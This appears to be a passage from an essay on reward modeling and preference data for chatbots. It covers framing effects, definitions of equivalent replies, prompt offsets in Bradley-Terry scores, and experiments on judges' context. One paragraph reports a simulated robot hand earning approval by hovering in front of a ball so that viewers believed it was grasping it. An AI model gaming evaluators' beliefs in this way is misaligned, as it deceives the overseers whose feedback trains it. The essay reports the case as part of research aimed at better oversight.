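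The idea builds on a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, which *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) describes in detail. Participants read that Mary had left a glass on her kitchen table and returned to find that its contents had changed. She then described the glass, and participants said whether it had been full or empty before. When Mary called it "half full", 50% said it had been full, compared with 80% when she called it "half empty". The gap was wider for a glass that was a quarter full, where 35% said it had been full after "a quarter full" and 94% after "three quarters empty". For a glass that was three quarters full, the figures were 56% and 79%, a difference in the same direction but not statistically significant.

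Listeners would be wrong to draw this inference if speakers chose their frames at random. Sher and McKenzie tested the speakers in a follow-up reported in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted all the dice, some towards the rare colour and others towards the common one. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of participants said that black had come up three times out of six if black was the rare colour, compared with 36% if it was the common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

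These figures show how a listener could learn something from the wording. Suppose a listener hears that black came up three times out of six, can't see the die, and thinks it equally likely that black is the rare colour or the common one. The probability that black is rare is then 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had said instead that white came up three times out of six, it would be 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%, assuming that everyone who didn't mention black mentioned white. Both sentences state the same result. In general, let "A" and "B" be the two frames and C some background fact that matters to the listener. Then

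if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), it follows that P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

If speakers use frame "A" more often when C is true, hearing "A" is better evidence for C than hearing "B", so the two frames are not information equivalent.

In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had one full glass of water and one empty one. As an apparent preliminary, the experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place a cup on a marked square. Some were asked for "a half-full cup" and others for "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards suggested that participants did not know what the experiment was about, so listeners seem to pick up what the wording implies about the glass's earlier state without trying.

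A frame can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases, and asked them to report on the team to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to describe the team by its success rate when it was brilliant than when it was hopeless. A supervisor who hears that 30 of 50 projects succeeded therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears that 20 of 50 failed.

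Sher and McKenzie accept that anything that follows from a statement A also follows from a logically equivalent statement B. But they point out that a listener also learns that the speaker said "A", which is a different fact from the speaker's having said "B", so the two statements need not lead to the same decision. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* criticizes researchers for treating frames as if an experimenter could surgically implant them in a subject's brain. It is easy to make the same mistake with chatbots, since a judge reads a reply that some system produced in answer to somebody and can learn more from it than its logical content.

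*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these inferences change people's ratings, using 414 students and a fictional basketball player. Students who read that he "made 40% of his shots" rated his value to a team at 4.93 out of 10 on average, against 3.42 for those who read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the two frames and guessed what share of shots a typical player makes. Their guesses averaged 42% after the "made" frame and 49% after the "missed" frame. Each student in a third group saw one of these guesses and a neutral description of the player with both percentages. Their ratings still differed, averaging 5.50 when the guesser had read the "made" frame and 4.46 when the guesser had read the "missed" frame.

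The inference was therefore enough to make ratings differ, even though the third group had never seen a one-sided frame. Here a change of meaning affected an evaluation, a link that the experiments on letters and cheques could not test. The effect in the third group was about half the usual size, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were less affected by the frame, as one would expect if they already had a good idea of what is typical.

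In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) report mixed results from a larger test, with six experiments and 1,211 people in all. The effect of the frame shrank consistently when speaker and listener were competitors instead of collaborators, which suggests that people discount hints from someone who may want to mislead them. It shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. Listeners can infer little from such a constrained choice, so inference probably isn't the whole explanation.

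Two chatbot replies can also be information equivalent even though users draw different conclusions from them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, observe that a frame carries no information if an experimenter assigns it at random. Suppose a chatbot chose at random between "half full" and "half empty". Its choice would reveal nothing about the glass, so the two replies would be information equivalent. Users who assumed that it chose its words as a person would might still take "half empty" to mean that the glass had been fuller.

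### Conveyed meaning, and a comparison

The coin-tossing chatbot requires a definition based on what readers understand. Two utterances have the same conveyed meaning if a reasonable reader in the user's position would take the same message from both. That reader knows what the user knows, including the earlier conversation, but has no special knowledge of how the software works. By this definition, "I've got a shift tonight" and "I have to work" are equivalent as answers to a party invitation, but the food reply after prompt B is not equivalent to the food reply after prompt A. Because most implicatures survive rewording, paraphrases within one context will usually be equivalent.

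The table applies the five definitions to four pairs of replies. To include pairs from different contexts, it broadens information equivalence to mean that both replies give their readers the same information relevant to a decision. It also treats "Use 200 grams" as the claim that the recipe needs 200 grams.

| Definition | "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", after one question | "Half full" and "half empty", said by Mary | The food reply after prompts A and B | "Use 200 grams", to a cook with a scale and a cook without |
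|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same string | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Mutual entailment | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Mutual entailment given the question | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Information equivalence | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Same conveyed meaning | Same | Different | Different | Same |

Adding the question does not help with the food reply, because the reply is already a complete sentence and takes none of its stated content from the prompt. Its suggestion about kidneys is an implicature, which entailment doesn't cover.

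Within a single context, same string is the finest of the five definitions. Mutual entailment is coarser, and mutual entailment given the question is coarser still, provided that the question doesn't change what the words refer to. Information equivalence, as Sher and McKenzie originally used it, applies only to logically equivalent frames, so it is finer than mutual entailment. In the stretched sense, it also counts replies as equivalent when their stated contents differ in ways that don't matter to the decision, so it is neither finer nor coarser than mutual entailment. The same is true of conveyed meaning. Across contexts, same string is no longer the finest, because it counts the two food replies as equivalent, while information equivalence and conveyed meaning don't.

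Only same string and mutual entailment can be defined over reply strings alone. The other three need pairs of a context and a reply.

All five definitions fail on the pancake example because the two cases have the same meaning but differ in value. A reward equivalence class must therefore also account for the reply's value to the user.

### How finely to divide contexts

If every context counted as new, a reward model would have no cases to treat alike, and ratings could never be inconsistent. A judge might repeat a comparison after three days and choose the other reply, and one could still say that the two choices did not conflict, because the passing of three days had changed the context.

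The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem for preferences in general in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the usual requirement that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c.

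Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly when he has turned down the mountains but not when he has turned down Rome, so these are two different outcomes. Once he counts them separately, his preferences are no longer circular. But anyone with circular preferences could do the same by describing each option partly in terms of the alternative, and transitivity would then rule out no preferences at all.

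Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence therefore succeeds if it can be rational to care about cowardice. Someone who defended circular preferences by pointing out that one choice took place on a Tuesday would need a reason to care about the day.

Judgments of chatbot replies can form the same kind of circle. Suppose a judge prefers reply 1 to reply 2, reply 2 to reply 3, and reply 3 to reply 1, all after the same prompt. No set of scores can put each winner above its loser. The judge could claim to be consistent by treating "reply 1 shown beside reply 2" and "reply 1 shown beside reply 3" as different items. But if the user will see only the chosen reply, the rejected one makes no difference to them, and under Broome's limit the two items are the same. The limit also gives the right answer in the earlier examples. Weak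 kidneys are a reason to prefer a different reply, and so is the lack of a kitchen scale, which none of the five definitions covered.

Broome intended this solution to challenge the view, associated with David Hume, that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent, whatever they are. If consistency means nothing until we decide which differences it is rational to care about, rationality must require more than consistency. A developer faces a practical version of this problem. A developer can't determine from ratings alone which contexts to treat alike, so somebody has to make that judgment, and people will disagree about it. The limit is also loose, because if it can be rational to prefer a chattier tone simply because one likes it, a great many differences of wording will count.

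Ties do not avoid this problem, because a judge may call two replies equal without being exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues describe someone who values one attribute between two and three times as much as another. If a judge values accuracy over friendliness in this way, a reply that loses one point of accuracy and gains two and a half points of friendliness is neither better nor worse than the original. Adding another tenth of a point of friendliness improves the new reply, but it is still neither better nor worse than the original. Both versions tie with the original, so grouping tied replies would put all three in one class, even though the second version is plainly better than the first.

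### When a new description may change the score

Broome's limit applies to outcomes, and a parallel principle, description invariance, applies to wording. It holds that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same decision. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman treated it in 1986 as a basic requirement of rational choice. Any training method that penalises a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently relies on a similar principle.

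Their best-known evidence that people violate the principle comes from a choice between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one description, the first programme will save 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other description gives the same outcomes as deaths, so 400 people will die for certain under the first programme, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In a recent version by McKenzie and colleagues, among the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test, 71% chose the certain option when the description mentioned lives saved, but only 55% did when it mentioned deaths.

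Whether this is irrational depends on what "equivalent" means. Sher and McKenzie replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, under which people may rationally respond differently to two frames if the choice of frame tells them something useful. They are cautious about applying this to the disease problem. In one preliminary study, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, so it remains unclear what listeners could infer when both options share one frame. *On glasses half full or half empty* similarly argues that one must establish how a rational listener would understand the options before asking whether the choice was rational.

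Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, states this principle more exactly. People can reasonably evaluate one thing differently under two descriptions if, for all they know, the descriptions refer to different things or reflect different contexts, and if that difference would justify a different evaluation. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man can reasonably admire the speeches of one more than those of the other. A customer who tries on a yellow dress and rates its fit higher when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" is being unreasonable, because the brand has no bearing on the fit. By the same reasoning, a judge rating only the accuracy of a reply should ignore a more confident tone unless confidence is evidence of accuracy.

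The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that people can rationally evaluate something differently under two descriptions even when they know both describe the same thing. McKenzie and colleagues connect his argument with conflicts of value, such as Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. "Joining the fight" and "leaving my mother" describe one act, and each brings out something the student cares about. On Bermúdez's view, a rational person should be able to move between such perspectives, and some framing effects reflect that ability.

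Fisher replies that part of the motivation for this view is to bring the theory of rationality closer to what people do. If most framing effects are reasonable responses to different information, they don't violate the refined principle, and there is less need to restrict it. She acknowledges that Bermúdez has other arguments. Sartre's student is hard to explain as a case of missing information, since he knows all the relevant facts. One can still say that his values do not rank the two options, so either choice is permissible and the description only settles which one he makes. For chatbot replies, that seems the safer reading. If two replies give the user the same information and a judge prefers one because of a perspective its wording brought to mind, another wording could have produced the opposite preference, and a developer would have little reason to build either preference into the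 reward model.

People's own opinions don't settle whether two descriptions are equivalent. When McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was "85% lean" than when it was "15% fat". After seeing both descriptions together, only 15% of all participants changed a rating, most of them to make the two match. Fisher, however, cites older studies in which people typically gave the same answer once they could consider both frames.

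She also questions whether people interpret a description the same way when they see it beside its alternative as when they see it alone. This matters for preference judgments because a judge usually sees two replies side by side, while the user sees only one. A judge who reads "85% of patients survive" next to "15% of patients die" may notice that they state the same fact and call it a tie, even though each would have left a patient with a different impression.

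### The case for scoring only what a reply states

One could reasonably ask judges to score only what a reply states, against fixed criteria such as whether it is true and whether it includes the necessary warnings. Judges can usually agree on what a sentence states and check it against a source, but they agree less about what it suggests. In the game with coloured shapes, about a third of the players read the messages mostly literally, and American voters accepted more implied meanings from their own party's candidate. A score based on implied meaning would therefore depend partly on who the judge is.

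The philosophy of language gives this view some support. In her earlier paper, Fisher argues that the framing experiments make sense only if we distinguish what a sentence means on its own from what it conveys in use. The different effects of "half full" and "half empty" are puzzling only if the two phrases share some content. That shared content could give judges something stable to score.

Sentence structure can also bias readers. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which state that the two groups are equal but treat boys as the standard. They gave 597 people a short report on research that had found equal performance. Half read a version that treated boys as the standard, and half read one that treated girls as the standard. Participants then said which group was naturally more skilled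 and identified the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who did not point to the sentences comparing the groups, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, against 35% when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%.

The implied message, a stereotype, therefore swayed some readers much more than others. In a separate test, people who chose the group that served as the standard were also better at detecting what such sentences imply, averaging 80% correct compared with 70% for the rest. Judges who are good at noticing implied meanings may also be somewhat more likely to believe them, and so might see nothing wrong with the sentence about girls.

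But the same experiment is a reason not to rely on stated content alone. Both versions of the report state that girls and boys do equally well, so a judge who scored only that would rate them the same, even though many readers would believe something different after reading them. The food reply after prompt B would pass as well. A criterion that required a warning about kidneys would catch it, but someone would have to read the prompt to know the warning was needed, and developers can't write such a criterion in advance for every prompt. Training a chatbot on stated content alone would also not discourage true but misleading replies.

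The best answer to the literal view is to keep fixed criteria and make one of them about the reader. Developers can ask judges what a user who wrote this prompt would probably conclude about taking the drug, and whether that conclusion is true, rather than whether they sense a bad implication. Judges can write the conclusion down for others to check. This approach still accepts much of the literal view, since stated content deserves its own score and may be all that matters for a sum or a date. Developers also have to specify whose reading counts and use several judges, because one person's paraphrase may reflect their prejudices. When careful judges still disagree about what the user would conclude, the reply has no single conveyed meaning and doesn't belong in any one class. A developer could then record the range of readings, or ask how bad the worst plausible one would be for the user.

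## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal

A developer who has decided what "equivalent" should mean still needs data to find out which replies are equivalent. Most of this data consists of choices between two replies to the same prompt, and such choices leave some questions unanswered no matter how many judges make them.

### Prompt offsets

Take any reward function r(x, y) and add an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the reply. This amount is a prompt offset. Rafailov and colleagues call the old and new functions equivalent and prove that they predict the same choices. Under the new function, the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

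exp(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) / [exp(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) + exp(r(x, y₂) + f(x))].

Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), every term in the numerator and denominator contains the factor exp(f(x)), which cancels and leaves the original probability. The proof also covers rankings of three or more replies, because each step of a ranking has a probability of the same form.

An analyst can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, such as 10 for one and −300 for the next, without changing how well the reward function fits the choices. Suppose the function scores a string lower after prompt B than after prompt A. Adding the difference to every score after B produces a function that fits the choices equally well and gives the string the same score after both prompts. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot show whether a string deserves the same score after two prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025)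 describes a similar problem with subject areas. If judges compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that training a reward model supervises only differences between scores. A real reward model still outputs a definite number for every prompt and reply, and because it is a single neural network, it can't move its scores for one prompt without disturbing the others. But no judgment pushes the offset towards a particular value, so the offset depends on the network's starting weights and on side effects of learning other things. Some developers set it by convention, for instance by shifting the scores so that they average zero for each prompt.

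The offset is harmless when developers train a chatbot. They usually train it to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting version. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best chatbot under this objective gives reply y to prompt x with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting version's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies these weights by the same factor for every reply to a prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

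A developer runs into problems when comparing scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every reply that scores below zero or by penalising a reward model that scores "the same" reply differently after two prompts.

### What survives an offset

Suppose the chatbot's alternative to the food reply is now "Ask your doctor first." With invented numbers again, a reward model scores the food reply 2.0 and the doctor reply 1.0 after prompt A, where the user asks about an upset stomach. After prompt B, where the user mentions weak kidneys, it scores them −1.0 and 1.5. The food reply leads by 1.0 after A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will choose it 73% of the time. After B it trails by 2.5, so the predicted rate is 7.6%.

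| Scores | Food reply after A | Doctor reply after A | Food reply after B | Doctor reply after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Add 10 to both scores after B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Add 3 to both scores after B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Make each prompt's scores average zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 |

Every row gives the same predicted choices, 73% and 7.6%, but the change in the food reply's score from A to B differs. It falls by 3 points in the original scores, rises by 7 if the analyst adds 10 to every score after B, and stays the same if the analyst adds 3. If the scores are shifted to average zero after both A and B, it falls by 1.75. A developer who discarded replies with negative scores would block the food reply after B using the original scores but allow it using the scores with 10 added, though the judges' choices give no reason to prefer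 either set.

The rows do agree on how far the food reply's lead falls between the prompts. Writing y₁ for the food reply and y₂ for the doctor reply,

[r(A, y₁) − r(A, y₂)] − [r(B, y₁) − r(B, y₂)] = 1.0 − (−2.5) = 3.5.

An offset for A cancels within the first bracket, and an offset for B cancels within the second, so neither affects the 3.5-point result. If scores depended only on the string, apart from an offset for each context, the result would be zero for every pair of strings. A result of 3.5 shows that the context changed how good the two replies are relative to each other, but not which of them changed. For example, if the analyst adds 3 to the scores after B, the food reply's score is the same in both contexts and the doctor reply's score has improved by 3.5.

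To measure this quantity, a developer needs judgments of the same two strings after both prompts. Ordinary datasets will rarely contain such judgments, since chatbots write new replies to each prompt, but they are easy to collect. With 100 judges for each prompt, the standard error would be about 0.44 points, so a true difference of 3.5 points would be easy to detect. Determining the offset itself would require comparing replies to different prompts.

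### Judges who don't look closely

The calculation takes the Bradley-Terry formula for granted. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers judges who examine some comparisons more carefully than others. Under Bradley-Terry, the score gap equals the log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a judge picks one reply divided by the chance that the judge picks the other. In Xing's model,

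log odds = η + β × (true gap),

where β is the judge's attention, which is zero or more, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the more familiar format. A vote that splits evenly may mean that two replies are equally good. It may also mean that one is much worse in a way that few judges noticed.

Suppose first that there are no defaults. Inattention can then shrink a gap but never reverse it. If the food reply had led by 1.0 after one prompt and 2.5 after another, the true gap might have been 2.5 both times, with judges only 40% as attentive to the first prompt. The ibuprofen case is more secure because the preference reverses, although the figure of 3.5 would still depend on how attentive the judges were.

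With defaults, even a reversal in the votes may not mean that the rewards reversed. Judges might habitually pick any reply that mentions a doctor when the user mentions an illness. If that habit added 3.5 points to the doctor reply after B, the food reply could lead by 1.0 in reward after both prompts and still trail by 2.5 in the votes after B. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. More votes don't help, since they only give a more precise estimate of the one number on the left of the equation.

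Measurements other than choices might show how large a difference people see between two replies. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices showed which bar people thought was closer but almost nothing about how large the difference was. Response times gave some of that information, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging tilted bars is much simpler than judging medical advice, so it is uncertain whether response times would be as useful for chatbot replies.

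Researchers can at least use choices to test whether a single score per reply is adequate. If each reply has one score, the log odds for reply 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 must add up to zero, as must those around any longer loop. Xing checked this with 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots, and treated each chatbot as one item. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each chatbot had one true score. No single set of scores fits those votes exactly, but the misfit is small and could come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from uneven attention.

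### Misreading the context and misjudging within it

So far we have assumed that the judge knows the context. Real prompts often specify only part of it, so the judge in the intent-utility model of Pitis and colleagues must first infer the user's intent i. For a known intent, the judge chooses between replies by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the utility u(i, y) of each reply y as its score.

Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They suspect that many, perhaps most, preference judgments are non-basic, because some further fact about the user could reverse them.

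Now divide the possible intents into contexts z, such as "the user has healthy kidneys" and "the user has weak kidneys". For a given prompt, let p(z) be the true probability of each context and g(z) the true gap in utility between two replies in that context. A reward model has its own estimates of these, q(z) and h(z). If the right way to handle uncertainty is to average over the contexts, the true gap is the sum of p(z)g(z) over all contexts, and the model's gap is the sum of q(z)h(z). The model's error is the difference between them. Subtracting and adding the sum of p(z)h(z) gives

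Σ p(z)g(z) − Σ q(z)h(z) = Σ p(z)[g(z) − h(z)] + Σ h(z)[p(z) − q(z)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

size of the error ≤ Σ p(z)|g(z) − h(z)| + Σ |h(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|.

This is the bound of Pitis and colleagues. The terms with g(z) − h(z) measure how badly the model judges replies within each context. The terms with p(z) − q(z) measure how badly it infers the context, and they count for more when the choice between the replies depends heavily on the context.

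For example, a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back without mentioning their kidneys. The food reply leads the doctor reply by 1.0 if the user's kidneys are healthy and trails by 2.5 if they are weak. Suppose that 20% of people who write this prompt have weak kidneys. The true gap is then 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.3. A reward model estimates that only 10% have weak kidneys and that the food reply trails by 2.0 for them, so its gap is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.7. In the bound, 0.1 of the 0.4-point error comes from misjudging the replies for users with weak kidneys and 0.3 from underestimating how common such users are. The two parts add up to the exact error here, but they often add up to more because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in the actual error.

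If there is only one true context and the model settles on one guess, the bound simplifies to the model's error in the true context plus the difference between its gaps in the true and guessed contexts. A model that judged perfectly in both ibuprofen cases but treated prompt B as prompt A would have no error of the first kind. Its whole error would be the 3.5-point difference between the two gaps.

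The split between error in inferring the context and error in judging the replies depends on how much the contexts specify. With no added context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error lies in judging. At the other extreme, if a context stated which reply is best, judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the best reply. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. If so, it may be worth paying annotators to describe the likely context instead of only ranking replies. To test whether models could use such descriptions, the researchers built datasets in which an added context reverses the preference.

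The averaging is an assumption about what judges should do, and ordinary preference data don't follow it. Suppose that 80% of the judges imagine a user with healthy kidneys, 20% imagine one with weak kidneys, and each group votes accordingly. The food reply gets 60% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes would learn a gap of about 0.41, not 0.3.

### When the message changes too

The utility u(i, y) treats the reply as a fixed string and does not account for what it conveys in context. Let m(c, y) be the message that y conveys in context c, and let v(i, m) be the value of that message to a user with intent i. The reply's utility is then v(i, m(c, y)), so a new context can change it by changing the user's intent, the message, or both.

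Pairwise choices cannot show whether context changes what a reply conveys or how much the user values what it conveys. Suppose a table of scores fits every choice anyone has made, and it gives the food reply 2.0 after A and −1.0 after B. One explanation is that the reply conveys the same message in both contexts, that many people take ibuprofen with food, and that this message is worth 2.0 to the user with the upset stomach and −1.0 to the user with weak kidneys. Another is that value depends only on the message, and the message changes with context. The reply conveys "food will help your stomach" after A, which is worth 2.0, and "ibuprofen is all right for you" after B, which is worth −1.0.

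The analyst can treat every other entry in the table the same way, so a change of value alone, a change of meaning alone, or a mixture of the two can reproduce all the scores and therefore all the choices. Unlike the offset problem, this ambiguity would remain even if the analyst knew the true score of every reply after every prompt.

Lang and Forré (2025) study a closely related problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. A developer who takes that approval at face value will reward the hand for hovering in front of the ball, but one who knows what the viewers believed can reward grasping instead.

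In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator believes that certain features are present to certain degrees and adds up their values. Some description of this kind always fits the feedback. In the extreme case, the only feature is "goodness" and the evaluator reports how much of it seems to be present, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. Feedback is more informative if the developer knows what the evaluator believed each time, and if those beliefs vary enough. If evaluators only ever see stomach advice and a reassurance about kidneys together, the developer can learn the combined value of the two from their scores, but not the value of either. To learn the separate values, the developer would need some replies that convey one without the other.

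The two explanations call for different fixes. If the food reply does badly after B because of what it implies, a few more words could fix it, but if it does badly because advice about meals is no use to someone with weak kidneys, the chatbot needs to say something else. The explanations can also lead to different predictions for new prompts. Suppose the same user asks, "I have weak kidneys and I'm writing a leaflet. Do people usually take ibuprofen with food?" The food reply now answers the question and carries much less suggestion that the user may take the drug. An analyst who assumes that a message's value depends only on the user's health would expect the reply's score to recover if the implication had been the problem, and to stay low otherwise.

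Choices could then separate the two explanations, but only under this assumption, which is doubtful, since someone writing a leaflet also wants different information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such assumptions can matter. It examines people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, such as a car speeding towards a wall and a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual assumption is that people compare the rewards collected during each stretch, which would favour the car that hasn't hit anything yet. If people instead compare how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions, unlimited choices are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual assumption offers no such guarantee.

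### Two proposals for separating meaning from value

Besides making stronger assumptions, a developer can collect other kinds of data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each piece of feedback as ruling out some reward functions, leaving only those compatible with all of it. Two kinds of data might rule out explanations that choices alone do not. Both are proposals, and the numbers used to illustrate them are invented.

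Researchers can ask judges what they took the reply to say. Repeating the comparison is no substitute. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions to find judges who have no real opinion, such as one who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. But they point out that this misses people who interpret a criterion differently from others but consistently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, and so will a judge who always reads the food reply as a yes. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest methods that include cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people how they understood a question.

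*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* uses a format that takes less effort. Participants read a short exchange and rated how likely an implied belief was on a seven-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain". Five people rated each item, and the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. For the ibuprofen case, one could ask how strongly the reply suggests that this user can safely take the drug. If the meaning changes, the rating should be higher after B than after A. In the pancake case, where the value changes instead, every claim about the recipe should get the same rating for both cooks.

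The question can suggest the idea to a judge, so different people should give the ratings and the preferences, and some should first describe the message in their own words. Because judges also know that weak kidneys make ibuprofen risky, they would have to rate what the reply suggests rather than what they believe. The questions may also get judges to read both replies in full. De Langis and colleagues found that judges often don't finish reading the reply they reject, and suggest comprehension questions as a remedy.

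Ratings can show that the message and the preference changed together, but not that one caused the other. The second proposal is therefore to remove the implicature and see whether the preference follows. A developer adds a clause that cancels it: "Many people take ibuprofen with food, though that doesn't mean it's safe for you." For comparison, other judges see a harmless clause of similar length: "Many people take ibuprofen with food, though some prefer to have it with milk." Each version competes with the doctor reply after both prompts. The results might look like this:

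| Version of the food reply | Lead over the doctor reply after A | Lead over the doctor reply after B | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the harmless clause | 1.0 (chosen 73% of the time) | −2.5 (7.6%) | 3.5 |
| With the cancelling clause | 0.8 (69%) | −0.5 (38%) | 1.3 |

After A, the clause has little effect because there is no implied permission to cancel. After B, it reduces the food reply's deficit by 2.0 points. The difference between the prompts shrinks from 3.5 to 1.3 points, which would suggest that the implicature accounted for about 2.2 points. Prompt offsets cannot affect these figures, because they are all based on comparisons between replies to the same prompt. If context changed only the value of the food reply, the clause should have about the same effect after both prompts, and the difference should stay near 3.5.

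People do respond when a line cancels an implied belief, though less reliably in natural speech than in invented dialogues. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates* included 50 items from recorded telephone conversations. For 72% of these, participants on average accepted the implied belief and then rated it lower after the cancelling line, compared with 90% for the invented two-line dialogues. A developer would therefore need many prompts and should check the ratings for each before interpreting the preferences.

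A more serious problem is that the cancelling clause is also a warning, which is more useful to the user with weak kidneys. The food reply could recover after B because the warning made it more useful, even if no judge had read the original as giving permission. Adding the clause to the doctor reply too would only partly fix this, because that reply already urges caution and gains less from a second warning.

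A better check is to add a clause that states the supposed implicature outright, such as "Many people take ibuprofen with food, and it's fine for you too." *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates* used such strengthening lines to test language models. The added clause should lower the score of the food reply after B only slightly if judges had already read the reply as permission, and sharply if they had not. It gives the user no useful warning, so it avoids the problem with the cancelling clause. But judges may punish an open falsehood more than an implied one. A small drop would therefore be good evidence that the implicature was already there, while a large drop could mean either that it wasn't or that judges are more lenient towards implied falsehoods.

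## Experiments that change the context shown to human judges

The simplest way to test whether context affects people's judgments is to keep the replies fixed and change only what the judges know about the conversation. Two studies from 2024 did this, one by hiding the earlier conversation and the other by adding facts about the user. Both asked judges how good the replies were, not what the replies conveyed, so neither can show that context changed what the judges took them to mean. Other experiments measured more directly what people understood, but most didn't involve chatbots.

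### Hiding the earlier conversation

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took replies from 40 conversations in which one person wanted a film to watch and another recommended some. The conversations typically had ten or eleven messages of about 14 words each. Crowdworkers rated the same replies after seeing none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers per reply rated relevance by judging whether the recommended film matched the user's request. Three workers rated usefulness as "very", "somewhat" or "not useful", and they also saw the user's next message.

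Workers who saw no history gave more favourable ratings on both questions. Siro and colleagues explain that these workers had no evidence against the recommendation. If the user had asked for something like the last film, a worker who couldn't see which film that was tended to assume the suggestion fitted. Grice's maxim of Relation predicts this. Assuming relevance helps in ordinary conversation, but a judge is supposed to notice when a reply isn't relevant.

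The history also affected how well the workers agreed. Siro and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question | No history | Part of the history | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Usefulness | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Workers agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full history, because it sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might reply that they planned to watch it. Workers then disagreed about whether the suggestion was useful.

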